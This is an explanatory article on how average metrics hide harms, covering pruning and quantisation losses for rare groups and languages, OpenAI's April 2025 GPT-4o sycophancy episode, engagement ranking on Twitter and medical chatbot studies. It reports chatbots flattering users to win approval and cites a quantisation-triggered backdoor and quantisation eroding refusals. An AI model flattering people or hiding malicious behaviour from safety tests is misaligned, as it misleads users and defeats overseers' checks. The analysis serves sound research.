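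Pirazzini and Lange's search typically took about three hours and cost about $10. The new program had to solve between 500 and 70,000 problems, depending on the task and the program it replaced, before the time saved made up for the search, so a single analysis would finish sooner with the slow standard program.

A program can lose its safe behaviour on unusual inputs without anyone noticing. A programmer might include a check for missing or extreme values that almost never occur. Removing the check makes the program slightly faster on every ordinary input, and a timing test that contains only ordinary inputs will show only the speed gain. AlphaEvolve took a similar risk when it proposed removing bits it had identified as unnecessary from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Google required the new circuit to pass rigorous checks that it still worked correctly, which a speed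 test could not have shown.

Readability is harder to score. Maintainers might reject code that passes every test. Google DeepMind considers the readability of AlphaEvolve's scheduling program a significant advantage, because engineers can predict what the program will do and find the cause when something goes wrong. A search that scores programs only by speed does not favor readable ones.

Aït Aoudia and colleagues leave such trade-offs to the engineer, at least for the qualities they can measure. Their evaluator reports performance and running time separately, and the system returns a range of algorithms, from slower ones that perform better to faster ones that perform worse. The engineer can then see how much performance they would lose for each gain in speed before choosing an algorithm.

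## Smaller, cheaper models that lose accuracy for some groups and languages

An engineer who trades accuracy for speed usually sees one average accuracy figure for each option. But when developers shrink a model to save computing power, the loss in accuracy can fall mostly on a few kinds of image, groups of people or languages.

### Pruning and quantisation

Neural networks, the models behind image classifiers and chatbots, turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Most of a network's parameters are weights, the numbers it multiplies by. Large models have billions of weights. Storing them takes memory, and using them takes time and electricity.

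Pruning removes connections from a network by setting some of its weights to zero. A common method removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least.

Quantisation keeps the weights but stores each one with fewer digits. Developers typically train a model with 16 bits per weight and round the weights afterwards. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, describe the simplest way to round to *N* bits. It divides every weight by a scale *s* and keeps the nearest whole number:

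*s* = (largest weight, ignoring signs) ÷ (2^(*N*−1) − 1)

Four-bit quantization divides each weight by a scale, *s*, and rounds the result to a whole number. Here *s* is the largest weight, ignoring sign, divided by 7. If the weights are 0.70, 0.33, −0.21 and 0.04, then *s* is 0.1 and the stored numbers are 7, 3, −2 and 0. Multiplying these by *s* gives 0.7, 0.3, −0.2 and 0, close to the original weights. But if the first weight were 7.0, *s* would be 1 and the other three would round to zero. Better methods reduce this error by giving each small group of weights, often 128, its own scale.

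In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) shrank Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, from 131.4 gigabytes to 37.6 in a four-bit format and 22.8 in a two-bit format.

Developers usually report how much compute compression saves and how much average accuracy it loses, and by those measures it does well. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed half the weights of an image classifier, and its accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%.

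### What the average hid in image models

That classifier sorted photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories. Two training runs never produce quite the same model, so Hooker and colleagues trained 30 models at each level of pruning. They then tested whether each category's accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

With 90% of the weights removed, overall accuracy was 72.6%, and accuracy in 637 categories had changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some categories had gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain. Two methods of quantisation, which stored the weights in eight bits, affected fewer categories (119 and 144).

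Some of these results are due to chance, because the test for each category had a 5% false positive rate. About 50 of the 1,000 categories would have looked affected even if compression had affected them all equally. With 30% of the weights pruned, 68 categories looked affected, only slightly more than the 50 expected by chance. The evidence that pruning harms some categories more than others is therefore weak for light pruning, though it is strong for heavy pruning.

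Some of the labels used to score the models were also doubtful. The team asked 85 people to examine a sample that included images on which pruned and unpruned models disagreed. About 20% of the images on which the models disagreed had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%.

In a second experiment, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained models to detect blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled by sex and age. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table shows the error rates before and after the removal, calculated from the paper's starting rates and percentage increases.

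| Group | All errors | Wrongly labelled blond | Blonds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.3% → 6.6% | 2.7% → 3.1% | 22.0% → 29.6% |
| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Younger men | 2.3% → 2.5% | 0.8% → 0.9% | 60.5% → 66.0% |
| Older men | 2.5% → 3.7% | 1.1% → 2.3% | 66.9% → 71.5% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the false positives, which rose by about half for men but only 6% for women, and doubled for older men. They link this to the training data, in which 14% of the photographs showed blond women and 0.85% showed blond men.

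The full table only partly supports that account. Pruning raised total errors by about a quarter for both sexes, and the share of blond people the model missed rose more for women than for men. Older men fared clearly worse than average, but men as a whole did not. The most striking failure existed before pruning, when the model missed 63% of blond men despite an overall accuracy of 94.7%.

Developers often have no data on sex or age, so the same paper proposes a check that doesn't need it. The check picks out examples where most compressed models give a different answer from most uncompressed models. When 90% of the weights were removed, it picked out 3,229 CelebA photographs, and rare attributes were over-represented among them. A person can review that many photographs much more easily than a whole dataset.

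### Why rare cases may go first

Training reduces a model's average error. Learning a visual pattern that appears in thousands of photographs lowers that average more than learning one that appears in a few dozen, so the network learns common patterns first and uses its remaining capacity for rare ones. Compression then removes some of the network's capacity. Hooker and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and their results on a simpler dataset give it some support. When they pruned a model that sorted images into ten categories, pruning significantly affected only one category at 50% and two at 90%. They suspect that this network still had enough weights for its easier task.

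Average accuracy can hide a large loss for a small group. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for most people and 80% accurate for a subgroup that makes up 2% of the test set. If compression cuts the subgroup's accuracy to 50% and leaves everyone else's unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (98%) | 95% | 95% |
| Subgroup (2%) | 80% | 50% |
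| Average | 94.7% | 94.1% |

A 30-point loss of accuracy for the subgroup lowers the average by 0.6 points, as would a 0.6-point loss for everybody. The CelebA models' average accuracy happened to fall by the same amount, from 94.7% to 94.1%, when 90% of their weights were removed.

How long developers train the model also matters. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a later study of CelebA, used relatively long training times because they gave both higher accuracy and less bias.

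### Languages

For a language model, the rare cases include whole languages. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) compared original and quantised versions of four models. With a crude four-bit method, the largest model's scores fell by 0.7% in five European languages and by 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Languages with less text in a large web collection tended to lose more, as the capacity hypothesis predicts, though the comparison covered only nine languages.

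Marchisio and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics severely underestimate the harm from quantization. On 150 difficult prompts, human ratings of a better four-bit version fell by 16.0% among Japanese raters and 16.6% among French ones, while its automatic scores fell by 1.7% and 0.3%.

However, the two sets of percentages measure different things. Two equally good models should each win half of the comparisons, and a 16% loss means the quantised model won 42% of them. With 150 prompts, chance alone can easily move a win rate by four points. The raters also found no gap between scripts. Losses averaged about 10% for French and Spanish and about the same for Japanese and Korean, so the evidence that quantisation hurts non-Latin scripts more comes from the automatic tests.

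Marie and Fujita covered more languages, testing translation between English and 55 others. They used COMET, an automatic quality score that can be compared only within one language. These are their results for translation from English with the gentlest of the four methods they tried.

| Model and precision | French | Japanese | Bengali | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 80.8 | 85.7 | 76.1 | 42.0 |
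| Qwen3-8B, 4-bit | 80.6 | 85.6 | 75.2 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2-bit | 79.2 | 83.7 | 59.9 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, original | 81.0 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 4-bit | 80.9 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 2-bit | 79.8 | 84.2 | 78.9 | 58.7 |

Quantizing the models to four bits lowered their scores very little in any of these languages. At two bits, the smaller model lost 1.6 points in French and 16.2 in Bengali. The larger one lost only 2.0 in Bengali but 8.8 in Zulu. The losses also depended on the method, since another two-bit technique cut the smaller model's Bengali score to 34.4.

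Newer models still lose accuracy unevenly, and the pattern depends on the model. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) tested small models meant for phones and similar devices on a ten-option multiple-choice exam in eight languages. Quantized to four bits, a version of Google's Gemma 4 lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 3.9 in Hindi. A similar-sized Qwen 3.5 model lost 2.7 points in Arabic and none in English. Its Hindi score fell by only 2.1 points, but this may be because it started at 3.6%, well below the 10% expected from guessing, and had little room to fall.

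### When compression does little harm

Model size explains much of the disagreement between these studies. In Soualhi's tests, models with about two billion parameters lost 5.8 points on average, compared with 4.1 for those with about four billion. The 32- and 70-billion-parameter models that Marie and Fujita tested rarely lost more than one COMET point when quantized to four bits. This fits the idea that larger models have more spare capacity.

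*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS, a model from OpenAI, fell from 58% to 27% on a science quiz after quantisation, which is close to guessing on a four-option quiz. On the same questions, a Llama model lost no accuracy and a Qwen model lost almost none, so the language can't be the only cause of the drop.

Another possible cause is the calibration text. Many quantisation methods run sample text through the model to find which weights matter most, then store those weights more precisely. The sample is usually in English. Borgersen and Goodwin quantised Llama 3.3 70B with samples in English, Norwegian and Malayalam, and tested the results in English and Norwegian. They found no statistically significant differences between the sample languages, even at two bits.

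Their result is narrower than their title suggests. They showed that the choice of sample language made no detectable difference for one large model, but not whether quantisation itself harms performance in Norwegian more than in English. For two models about a tenth of the size, *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that samples in a mix of languages consistently worked better than English alone. Marie and Fujita also found a benefit from a non-English sample under heavy compression. A Bengali sample raised a two-bit model's score for translation into Bengali from 44.9 to 48.0 but made no difference at four bits.

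Developers can also recover some of the lost accuracy after compressing a model. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) describes a system that keeps one quantised model in memory and applies a separate correction for each language it detects. Each correction adds only 0.12% to the number of parameters.

### Bias and refusals

Quantisation can weaken a chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests even when the model's general scores remain good. The usual score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes earlier findings that quantised models returned to unsafe behaviour while their perplexity stayed low. Some also recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget.

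*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found sudden drops in safety in some models after quantising only the cache, which stores earlier results so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. Perplexity did not reveal these drops either. As with rare subgroups, the reason may be that refusals make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model can stop refusing requests without getting much worse at predicting that text.

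Safety test results for the original model may not hold for the compressed one. Attackers could exploit this. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) cites an attack that produces a model that behaves harmlessly at full precision but maliciously once someone quantises it.

Quantisation may amplify or suppress social bias in unexpected ways, according to *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which used 13 bias benchmarks. Much depends on what developers design the rounding to preserve. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) adds a penalty for bias to a standard quantisation method and reports a better balance between fairness and performance. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantisation step to restore refusals that a model had lost during further training.

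### Four measures of cost

The compute saved is also hard to measure. Developers may report the number of arithmetic operations, the number of parameters, the delay before a result or the energy used. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) shows that the first three measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

One of their examples is an image model that cuts each picture into square patches and processes the patches as a sequence. Larger patches mean fewer steps, but the part of the model that takes in each patch needs more parameters.

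| Patch width (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Time per image (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The version with 64-pixel patches has the most parameters of the four, but it is about 65 times as fast as the version with 8-pixel patches.

The number of operations can also be a poor guide to delay. Chips run some operations in parallel but must run others in sequence, and they often spend longer fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them. Dehghani and colleagues cite a technique that can remove 75% of a network's operations and still make it slower on a graphics processor. *The Framework Tax* (2023) likewise warns that operation counts often don't predict real-world efficiency.

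Pruning scattered weights by setting them to zero greatly reduces the number of operations a model needs in theory, but the hardware of 2021 could not skip those operations efficiently. A developer who removed 90% of a model's weights could lose accuracy on rare cases without getting close to a tenfold speedup.

Ranking by energy use can give yet another order. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) lists electricity use as a measure that doesn't depend on when or where a model runs, and chips can report their own power draw. Suppose one chip finishes a job in two hours at 300 watts and another finishes it in one hour at 700 watts. The second is twice as fast but uses more energy, 0.7 kilowatt-hours instead of 0.6.

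Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available efficiency measure. The most important one depends on the job. Delay is crucial for a program that must respond instantly, while the resources used in training matter more for a recommendation system that its owner constantly retrains. Training time is easy to game, because some settings make a model improve quickly at first but leave it less accurate in the end.

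### The case for cheaper models

Lower costs let more people use a model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026), Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

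Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. None of them measures translation, so the estimate can't show whether Bengali speakers are getting the same quality for less money. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

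Still, access has widened. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Cheap models may matter most to speakers of poorly served languages because, as Marchisio and colleagues point out, those languages are often spoken where computing power is scarce.

Someone without expensive hardware can't run the original 70-billion-parameter model, so the compressed version should be compared with other models that fit on their computer. An uncompressed Llama model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes and scored 45.5 for translation into Zulu in Marie and Fujita's tests. The 70-billion-parameter model compressed to two bits takes about 23 gigabytes, by Borgersen and Goodwin's figures, and scored 58.7. For a Zulu speaker whose machine can hold either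 one, the compressed model is the better choice, even though compression lowered its score far more in Zulu than in French.

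## A ChatGPT update that users rated well and that flattered them

Instead of relying on benchmarks, a company can ask users what they think. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the new version liked it, so the company released it to everyone. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. As a joke, one user asked ChatGPT for its opinion of a plan to open a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea "has potential". This example comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

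### How approval became part of the training

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published when it withdrew the update, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025 and described the training in more detail.

The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores the model's responses with several reward signals. They measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles for its models, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

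The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI had a good reason to use it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Such a signal can change which answer is preferred. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one.

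| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| User-feedback reward | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Total with 0% weight on user feedback | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Total with 20% weight on user feedback | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Total with 40% weight on user feedback | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Let *m* be the candid answer's lead on the main reward, *a* the flattering answer's lead on user feedback, and *w* the weight on user feedback. The flattering answer scores higher overall if *w* is greater than *m*/(*m* + *a*), which here is one third.

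The update also changed the chatbot's memory and added fresher data. OpenAI thinks that the update's changes, which each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In the example, two changes that each moved 20% of the weight away from the main reward would look harmless in separate tests, but the flattering answer would score higher once OpenAI combined them.

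How much weight user feedback needs to change which answer scores higher also depends on the question. On a maths problem, the main reward might score the right answer 0.8 higher than an agreeable wrong one, and user feedback would then need more than 80% of the weight to put the wrong answer ahead. When someone asks for personal advice, the main reward may score a good answer only slightly higher than an agreeable one, so a small weight on user feedback is enough. A model could therefore start to flatter people about their plans while its maths and coding scores stayed the same.

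### What each check showed

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |
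| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaves and feels in use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had explicitly discouraged sycophancy in its principles. The trial was also a weaker check than it looked, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the training. If the training had taught the model to win approval with flattery, that flattery would have improved the trial results.

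Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in their press investigation that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had also become an important measure inside the company. Four employees told them that trial users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The two sources differ on how clear the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a specific warning before the release.

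### The decision to release

OpenAI's update had good test results, but a few experts disliked it. The company chose to release it, a decision it later called "the wrong call", and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so staff changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

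The decision to release the update was easier to defend at the time. A company would release very few updates if it dropped every one that somebody disliked. Expert testers may often object to changes that users turn out to like, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers' instincts are right.

But OpenAI could also have delayed the update while it worked out what was bothering the testers. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A short delay would have done little harm compared with the risk of changing a chatbot that 500 million people used each week.

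Withdrawing the update didn't end the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain a pattern that continued through the spring and summer. The cases also don't show how often flattery was the cause.

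### Experiments with flattering chatbots

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on whether people rate flattery highly even when it serves them badly. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

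The team first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points, for a rate of about 87%. This comparison left out the roughly 70% of a typical model's replies that took no clear position, but the researchers found the same pattern when they included them. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

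In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from that forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows the estimated effect of flattery, in points on a seven-point scale.

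| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

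People who got the flattering reply were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they rated the reply more highly. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Changing the reply's tone did not significantly affect these judgements. People trusted the reply less when told that it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

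The experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that flattery misled people, because the forum's members had judged the users in those conflicts to be in the wrong.

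*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article by Lee (2026), describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or an ordinary popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

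In the 2026 study *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 participants had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

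The wording of a survey question therefore matters. Asking people whether they enjoyed a conversation favours flattering replies, while asking whether they learned anything may favour replies that challenge them. Better wording may not be enough, though, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies higher even when asked about quality.

### Engagement and stated wishes on Twitter

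Social media companies have long faced a similar choice between metrics. Many rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning what they expect a user to do with each post. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

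Tweets chosen for engagement expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets varied), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Participants wanted to see the engagement-based tweets only slightly more overall, by 0.06, and wanted to see the political tweets among them less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the site.

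The researchers also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based one, but hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore show them even more of what they already believe.

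This last result is tentative because the researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, and the algorithm had picked half of those for engagement. They also tried breaking ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

Asking Twitter users what they wanted revealed a problem that their behaviour had hidden. Asking users would not have been enough to reveal the problem with the GPT-4o update, because trial users said they preferred the new version and also came back to it more often.

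### The case for trusting users

Approval is still evidence that a product is useful. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Adults can also decide for themselves whether they want comfort or criticism, and a company that overrules them is being paternalistic. When OpenAI introduced the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

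This argument is strongest when people know what they are getting. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments didn't seem to. They often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical one. If someone wants an outside opinion and the chatbot repeats their own, it has failed by the user's own aims, even if they give it a thumbs-up.

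When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the advice also affects the other person, who doesn't get to rate it. Even a fully informed user's approval would leave out the other person's interests.

Withdrawing the April update may not have gone against users' wishes, since many of the complaints came from users who found the flattery absurd. Short trials may miss this reaction if praise is pleasant at first but grating by the twentieth time. But the people who complained were ChatGPT's most vocal users, and the majority who stayed silent may have been happy with the update.

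Return rates are hard to interpret too. OpenAI and MIT researchers followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. Either way, frequent use doesn't reliably indicate that someone is doing well.

### New release rules

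After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release. It would do so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if trials with users looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes offer early versions to volunteers.

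These rules would have allowed OpenAI to stop the April update, but the company did not say how serious a tester's concern must be, or who decides when testers' concerns conflict with the metrics.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with flattery they never notice. Letting users choose a personality addresses the complaint about paternalism, but people who pick a friendly chatbot may not expect it to be less honest.

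The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo included a goal of a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

Developers can reduce flattery. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut the share of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. But experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought that fully solving the problem would take bigger changes to how companies develop and train models.

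### How much newer models flatter

Newer models do better on some tests of sycophancy and worse on others. On one test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 14.5 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 5.2, according to *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. But Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists a sycophancy rate of 53% for the later GPT-5.2 and 34% for GPT-4o. With 100 test items, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

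Such conflicts arise partly because the tests measure different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which studies where in training sycophancy emerges, uses three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the second how often it repeats the user's opinions, and the third how far it protects the user's self-image. A model could keep its correct answers when users object and still tell everyone who asks about their divorce that they handled it well.

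Measures of sycophancy can also be unreliable. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that rewording a user's claim as a question substantially changes the measured sycophancy. It also notes that researchers typically have an AI model judge the responses without checking whether people would agree with its verdicts.

Reducing flattery can also go too far. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A test that only penalises agreement would give a needlessly discouraging chatbot a good score.

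OpenAI has since extended its checks on behaviour. In October 2025, it published results from new tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for conversations about mental health. By September 2026, models like GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's own staff could use them, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The overview lists the seven most important safety points about the GPT-6 Astra launch, and sycophancy is not one of them.

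Even a sound test may not show how a chatbot behaves in the app that people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares consumer apps with the interface that software developers use and finds that their levels of sycophancy differ. Companies often tune their apps to be warm and supportive, so a researcher who tests a model only through the developer interface could misjudge how much it flatters the public.

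## Medical chatbots that answer well alone and poorly with patients

Besides flattery, a chatbot's advice may fail to help because the patient leaves out an important symptom or misunderstands a good reply. A test that puts questions straight to the model can't detect either problem, because no patient takes part.

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. People who used a chatbot were worse at working out what might be wrong than people who used their normal sources, and no better at choosing where to go for help.

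### The experiment

The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in the late summer and autumn of 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The fourth, a control group, used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, such as the National Health Service's.

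Each person worked through one or two of ten scenarios, until every group had given 600 responses. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each described the patient's symptoms, some details of their life and their medical history, including irrelevant facts.

Participants then answered two questions. For the first, they chose the level of care they needed from five options, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right option for each scenario. For the second, they named every medical condition they thought relevant, and their answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from a list compiled by four other doctors. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

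| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | about 45–48% | about 43% |

The last row is approximate. Bean and colleagues report that the control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If 32% to 34.5% of chatbot users named one, then about 45% to 48% of the control group did. The 43% for choosing the level of care is the average for all four groups, which did not differ significantly. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

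The drop from about 95% to 34% probably overstates the models' ability. The scoring didn't penalise wrong answers, so a model that suggested five conditions would have had more chances to be right than participants, who named only 1.33 on average. Choosing a level of care is a fairer comparison because models and participants each picked one option. The models alone averaged 56.3% on this task, well above the 20% expected from guessing but not expert performance. Llama 3 alone did better than its users, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

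### Where the information was lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with over 90% of the time when they were given the whole scenario. Participants then named a relevant condition in only about a third of their answers. Some information was lost on the way from the participants to the models, and more was lost on the way back.

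The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what people had left out. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, and the other nine never did. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, describes someone who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones.

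In two conversations about the brain haemorrhage, a small difference in how participants described their symptoms changed GPT-4o's advice. One participant reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids and ordinary painkillers, and seeing a doctor if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The other participant described much the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was their worst ever. GPT-4o warned of meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and told them to get emergency help immediately.

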